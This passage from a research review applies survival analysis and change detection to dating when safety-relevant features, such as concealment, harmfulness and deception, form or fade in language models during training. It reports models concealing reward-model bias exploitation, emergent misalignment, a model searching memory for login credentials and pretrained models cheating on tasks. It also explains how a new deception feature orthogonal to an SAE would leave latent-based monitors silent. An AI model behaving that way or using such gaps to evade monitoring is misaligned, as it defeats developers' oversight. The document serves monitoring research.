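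| 53054, appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725, standard self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634, changes direction | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features, 53054 and 6725, separated the responses only after the last stage. Hoffend interprets this as the emergence of deflection features, but the numbers are differences in activation between two kinds of response, so they don't show whether a feature was already active on both. If a feature's activation was 0.30 on both kinds and training then raised it to 0.34 on concealing responses, the difference would rise from zero to 0.04 even though the feature already existed. Reporting each feature's activation on both kinds of response would distinguish a new feature from a new use of an old one.

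Feature 33404 is a better candidate for a new feature because Hoffend earlier found it absent in the original Llama model. Its difference fell about elevenfold between the first and second stages, then partly recovered. Comparing just the first and last stages would show only a moderate decline.

The experiment deserves much less weight than the others. One independent student ran it, and it covers one model and four features chosen from 43. The model processed existing responses without the questions that had prompted them, so its activations may differ from those produced when it writes an answer. Hoffend also averaged activations over each response before applying the SAE, used statistical tests that ignored the pairing, and did not use steering to check whether the features affect behavior. The experiment is worth repeating mainly because it suggests that the features linked to concealment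 can change from one training stage to the next. A monitor based only on feature 33404 would have lost nearly all of its signal just as the model learned to exploit the biases.

### Fading and repurposed features

Some safety-relevant features became less active during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On tests that tempted the model to misbehave, Anthropic found notable decreases in a feature for mystical and often harmful AI personas, and in another for attempts to make a model act misaligned. On questions about the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection decreased the most.

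A model may retain a concept even when the corresponding feature activates less on a particular set of prompts, so it would be premature to treat the fall in the persona features as their death. The model may still recognize a harmful persona in a story, and further training could make the persona active again. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a few thousand bad examples were enough to strengthen a toxic persona in a model that normally behaved well.

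A lower harmlessness reading on neutral prompts after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the model is losing the concept. When Nghiem and colleagues compared all their calibration runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variance in drift. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on math problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. But the math training did not make the models broadly misaligned.

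Training a new probe at each checkpoint would show whether the model still represents harmfulness, and steering with the probe's direction would show whether that representation still affects refusals.

Harmful changes can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1%, and the remaining case was ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the broad misbehavior and the narrow habit that had caused it did not fade together.

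A feature can also keep the same meaning but change its effect on behavior. While studying misbehavior in Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. This made it hard to attribute changes in behavior to increases or decreases in their activation.

In an early version of Mythos Preview, a feature for unsafe and risky code fired while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to continue, and weakening it made the model use ordinary methods instead, so both changes reduced the searches. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. The same level of activation could therefore accompany either misbehavior or a refusal.

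If post-training strengthened the link to refusal, the feature's effect on behavior might reverse while its activation stayed the same. A survival curve based on activation would not show this change, but researchers could detect it by repeating the steering test at each checkpoint and recording when the effect disappears or changes sign. They should count this separately from the loss of the feature, because the model still represents the concept.

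### Safety concepts before post-training

The toxic persona latent shows that at least some safety-relevant concepts form before fine-tuning, and Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with its pretrained version also suggests this. Directions for emotions were about equally active in both versions, but directions for personality traits related to rigor were more active in the final model.

Anthropic also took transcripts in which the final model was about to misbehave and had each version continue them. The pretrained version already showed many kinds of misbehavior. Cheating on tasks and excessive initiative became more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. However, the pretrained version's behavior is hard to interpret because it may have been imitating signs of misalignment in the opening of a transcript.

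None of these studies tracked a safety concept across pretraining checkpoints, so they do not show when truth, harmfulness or refusal first becomes readable. If a concept was present by the end of pretraining, they show only that it appeared at some point during pretraining, so its onset is left-censored.

Researchers could use public checkpoints, such as Pythia's, to narrow down when concepts like truth and harmfulness appear and fade. For truth, they could train a probe at each checkpoint on labeled true and false statements, then test it on statements about other subjects. For harmfulness, they would need harmful and harmless requests that share most of their words, such as how to make a poison and how to treat someone who has swallowed one, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting particular words.

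It is harder to tell when a refusal feature first appears, because a pretrained model has not been trained to refuse requests. A direction found at that stage might represent people refusing things in a story. Researchers could take that direction from the last pretraining checkpoint and test whether post-training reuses it by checking whether steering with it changes how often the finished assistant refuses. If it does, the refusal feature probably appeared before post-training, even though the behavior appeared later.

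## Predicting onset and raising an alarm

The simplest alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, such as a misalignment rate of 6%. A hazard model would instead estimate the chance of a crossing within, say, the next 50 steps. That could give developers time to act, but only if onset times follow similar patterns across training runs.

### A formula for the onset of induction heads

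The best evidence for such patterns comes from induction heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, an induction head carries information from the earlier "Potter" and makes "Potter" a more likely next token.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes B (sequences per update) and context sizes C (tokens per sequence). At each checkpoint, they showed the model a random sequence twice and measured how strongly its best head attended to the correct earlier token. They fitted three straight segments to this score over training and took the first bend as the onset. With six Pythia models added, they had 35 models and found that the number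 of updates before onset was about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

Pythia has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so the equation puts its onset at about 400 steps.

Predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the fit, because the number of tokens is U × B × C, so both sides of the comparison contain B × C. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. In that test, the equation explained 77 to 93% of the variance, which is still very good.

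The date of onset depends on what counts as onset. Aoyama and colleagues found that the attention pattern always appeared before models began to complete repeated sequences correctly. With a batch of 16 and a context of 64, their fitted equations put the attention pattern at about 16,000 steps and correct completion at about 83,000. With Pythia's settings, the gap is only about 40 steps. An internal sign can come before a behavior, but the lead time from one setup may be useless in another.

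In survival analysis, this equation is an accelerated failure time model, in which covariates stretch or shrink the time to an event. However, it doesn't account for censoring, because the researchers left out three context sizes at which induction heads never formed. A survival model would include those runs as censored at one billion tokens, when training ended.

### How much onset varies between runs

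Changing only the random seed had little effect on when induction heads formed. Across three seeds at each of six settings, the standard deviation was about 2% to 16% of the onset time.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads typically appeared between steps 512 and 2,000, with very similar timing across seeds. They began to appear earlier in larger models, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that size had no effect on induction heads. The two studies looked at different heads, so both results could be right, and size may matter for some heads but not others.

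The timing of larger changes in training can be less regular. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each Pythia run into phases. In Pythia-160M, the second transition came at about step 18,000, with a spread of only 800 steps between seeds. In Pythia-410M, it came at about step 35,000 with a spread of 24,000, even after they left out two unstable runs.

Those two runs began to deviate long before their test scores fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so an early deviation that is clear in hindsight may not be enough for a forecast.

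In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), models that began with weights already trained on English formed induction heads earlier than the baseline did. A hazard model fitted to runs that start from random weights could therefore mispredict onset in a model that starts from trained weights.

### One concept in one run gives one event

A developer who wants to predict when a deception feature will form in a new model can observe that event at most once, too late to use it in the forecast. The developer therefore has to estimate the hazard from other training runs or other concepts.

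Using other runs to predict onset requires many of them. A common rule of thumb is about ten events per covariate, so a model with four covariates would need about 40 runs in which the event happened. Resampling a few runs does not make up for having too few. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026), which measures how long training takes to leave a region of weight space, notes that three seeds can produce only ten different resampled sets.

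Examples of other concepts are easier to collect, because one run contains thousands. Stecher and colleagues used many features from the same run to learn to predict which would become carriers. Applying this approach to deception assumes that a deception feature forms in the same way as features with similar measurements. Their activity threshold excluded most rare concepts, so their data cannot be used to test that assumption.

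Carrying a hazard over to a larger model requires further assumptions. The event must mean the same thing in both models, the covariates must have the same effects, and the baseline hazard must match on the chosen clock. The induction-head results show how the second assumption can fail:

| Change in batch size, with context 1,024 | Average onset, in updates | Actual speedup | Speedup from the equation |
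|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | 3,200 to 970 | 3.3-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 128 to 512 | 970 to 810 | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold |

The equation assumes that larger batches keep helping at the same rate, but their benefit levels off, so the equation would probably predict onset too early for batches much larger than Pythia's.

The trait-space monitor had a similar problem. Nghiem and colleagues found that on the smaller models, its random forest missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while a linear regression on the same traits missed 16.6%. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest failed completely without retraining and the linear regression missed 34.5%, so the predictor that works best on familiar runs may not transfer best to new ones.

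### A hazard model for checkpoints

The event needs a fixed definition, such as a misalignment rate above 6% at two checks in a row. It should not depend on the same latent that the model uses as a predictor, or the forecast would be partly circular. A complementary log-log model could then be

log(−log(1 − h_j)) = α_j + β₁a_j + β₂d_j + β₃m_j + β₄r_j

Here h_j is the hazard in interval j. At the start of the interval, a_j is the latent's activity on a fixed set of texts, d_j is the drift in the model's activations, m_j is the share of risky training data, and r_j is the logarithm of the learning rate. The runs need different learning-rate schedules, or α_j and r_j would be impossible to separate.

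Nobody seems to have fitted such a model to the onset of a safety-relevant feature. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a logistic version to study when AI agents first made a claim that ended an episode. It treated agents that had made no claim by step 20 as censored.

Suppose the hazard is 0.02 per interval. The chance of the event within five intervals is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 10%. If the latent's activity rises enough to quadruple the underlying hazard, the chance becomes 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A threshold alarm might not go off in either case, but the hazard model would give the developer a reason to test more often in the second.

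This calculation assumes that the covariates stay constant for five intervals, but they may change. Landmarking avoids the need to predict those changes. One picks a step, keeps only the runs in which the event has not yet happened, and uses what is known at that step to predict whether it will happen within a fixed period. Suppose 80 of 100 runs have not crossed the threshold at step 200. The latent is active in 20 of them, and 10 of those cross the threshold by step 250. Three of the other 60 also cross it. The forecast for a new run is 50% if the latent is active and 5% if it is not. Repeating this at steps 210, 220 and so on updates the forecast as training continues.

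A joint model describes the latent's path and the event together. A simple version is

y(t) = a + bt + error

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(γ(a + bt))

The first line treats each reading y(t) as a noisy measurement of a smooth trend whose parameters, a and b, differ between runs. In the second, the hazard depends on the trend. One noisy reading therefore has less influence than it would in a landmark model, and the checkpoints can be unevenly spaced. Chen also covers neural networks that update a forecast as each new reading arrives.

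A joint model's weak point is that it extends the trend into the future. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested whether recent weight changes predicted the next few in image models and Pythia. In the large weight matrices, recent changes were mostly predictive only in small areas, which moved during training. Latent activity may be smoother than individual weights, but researchers would have to show this first. Landmarking seems the better starting point because it makes no assumption about the path latent activity will take.

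### Concepts that never form

Standard survival models usually assume that the event would happen eventually if training continued long enough. For some concepts, this is probably false. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of small Qwen models and retrained them on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 random seeds per setting. The results for the 500-million-parameter model depended on the mix:

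| Share of multiple-choice data | Result across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs scored near zero |
| 10% | Runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above chance |
| Over 20% | All runs scored around chance or above |

With 1.5 billion parameters, all runs scored around chance or above even at 10%.

A cure model allows for runs in which the event never happens:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₁(t)

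Here π is the share of runs in which the concept never forms, and S₁ is the survival function for the rest. Suppose π is 0.3 and S₁ is 0.5 at step 10,000, meaning the concept has formed in half of the runs where it eventually will. The concept is then still absent in 65% of runs (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), and in 46% of those it will never form. Once S₁ has fallen to 0.1, that share is 81%. A long wait without onset should therefore lower the forecast probability of onset, even if the hazard among the remaining susceptible runs is constant.

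A run that will never form a concept is hard to distinguish from one that will form it late, so researchers need to train well past the last observed onset to estimate π. They should also let π depend on covariates, such as properties of the training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text with controlled amounts of repetition. When a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens were repeated.

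The most serious problem for safety is that larger models might learn a dangerous concept that smaller ones can't, so studying only small models would miss it. In an addition task that Zhao and colleagues studied, one-layer models never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were, but many deeper models did. A developer who studied only one-layer models would have recorded no events in any number of runs and might have concluded that the ability never forms.

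### What the error rates mean in practice

Even with the trait-space monitor's low error rates (1.8% of dangerous checkpoints missed and 2.0% of safe ones flagged), the share of alarms that are correct, called the precision, depends on how common danger is:

precision = 0.982p / (0.982p + 0.020(1 − p))

where p is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous.

| Dangerous checkpoints | Precision |
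|---|---|
| 46%, as in the test | 98% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

If 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, a developer who checked 1,000 would catch about ten dangerous ones and get about 20 false alarms. That many false alarms is acceptable if each alarm triggers a behavioral test, but not if each one stops an expensive training run.

False alarms also add up within a run. With the test's 13 checkpoints per run, a safe run would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.98¹³) of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Requiring two flags in a row would cut this to about 0.5%, but it would delay true alarms by one checkpoint. Errors probably cluster, which would make the benefit smaller.

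None of the 12 safe runs actually raised a false alarm, which is better than the 23% figure. However, the exact 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 12 is 0% to 26%, so this result does not rule out 23%.

The evidence on timing is weaker. The alarm came no later than the behavioral change in 20 of 24 dangerous runs (exact confidence interval about 63% to 95%) and strictly before it in four of the 24 (about 5% to 37%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs came from only four models and two datasets.

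More frequent checkpoints would make lead times easier to measure. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public Pythia checkpoints too far apart to study how induction heads form, so its researchers retrained a 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps. Retraining a model that small takes little compute, but developers of large models have to choose the checkpoint spacing in advance.

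### Detecting a change without past events

Change-detection methods need no earlier runs in which the concept formed. They compare a feature's recent readings with its own baseline. One of the simplest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

C_k = max(0, C_{k−1} + (x_k − μ)/σ − 0.5)

Here x_k is the reading at checkpoint k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation during a stable baseline period. The sum C starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit, such as 4. Suppose seven readings are 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 1.4, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.5 standard deviations from the baseline mean. The sum is then 0, 0, 0.6, 1.5, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.3, so the alarm goes off at the seventh checkpoint. A fixed threshold of three standard deviations would have missed this small but lasting rise.

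If baseline readings are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once every 340 readings. During training, though, neighboring checkpoints are similar and many features change for harmless reasons, so false alarms could be much more common. CUSUM also cannot distinguish a dangerous change from an ordinary one, such as the drift caused by fine-tuning on safe answers. Researchers would still need some harmless runs for comparison to set a sensible alarm limit.

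Other change-point methods look back over a complete series. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measured how steeply the readability of linguistic information changes from one layer to the next in Pythia-410M. PELT, a method that divides a series into segments and penalizes each extra division, found a change at step 256, after which the average steepness was 67% higher. PELT is useful for dating an onset, but it needed later readings to find this one. The next public checkpoint is at step 512, so a live alarm could not have confirmed the change before then.

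CUSUM seems the most practical choice for a concept with no recorded onsets. A hazard model becomes worthwhile once a developer has enough similar runs to check whether the model's forecasts are right. For example, the event should occur in about 30% of runs with a 30% forecast.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

None of these methods can detect a concept that the measurements leave out. Suppose an SAE trained before fine-tuning has no latent for deception, and fine-tuning adds a deception feature at right angles to all of the SAE's encoder directions. If the new feature has strength a along the unit direction n, the activations change from x to x + an. The score of a latent with encoder direction w becomes

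w · (x + an) = w · x

because w · n is zero. Every latent fires exactly as before, so an alarm based on them stays silent however strong the new feature becomes. If n is also at right angles to the decoder directions and x, the squared reconstruction error rises by a². A developer could therefore monitor that error, but it also rises when old features rotate, and it does not show which concept is new.

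Retraining the dictionary at each checkpoint could give the new concept a latent, but someone would have to recognize what that latent represents. A crosscoder trained on the whole run could date the onset only after the run ended. The more direct solution is to collect examples of deceptive and honest text in advance and train a new probe on them at each checkpoint. This works only for concepts that someone has thought to look for.

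### Alarms for the loss of a feature

Detecting a loss is harder than detecting an onset, because a latent may be inactive only because the concept did not come up. A loss alarm therefore needs a probe set, a fixed collection of texts on which the concept should be active. Suppose a harmfulness latent fires on 180 of 200 harmful requests at one checkpoint and on 120 at the next. The fall from 90% to 60% is far too large to be sampling error. The probe set should also include similar harmless requests, so the developer can check whether the latent still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

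An alarm would not prove that the model had lost the feature, so the developer should check with a new probe and a steering test. For a safety feature, the developer should probably run both tests after the first alarm and record a loss only if the result holds at the next checkpoint. Waiting for a second alarm before testing would reduce false alarms, but the model could train without a working safeguard in the meantime.
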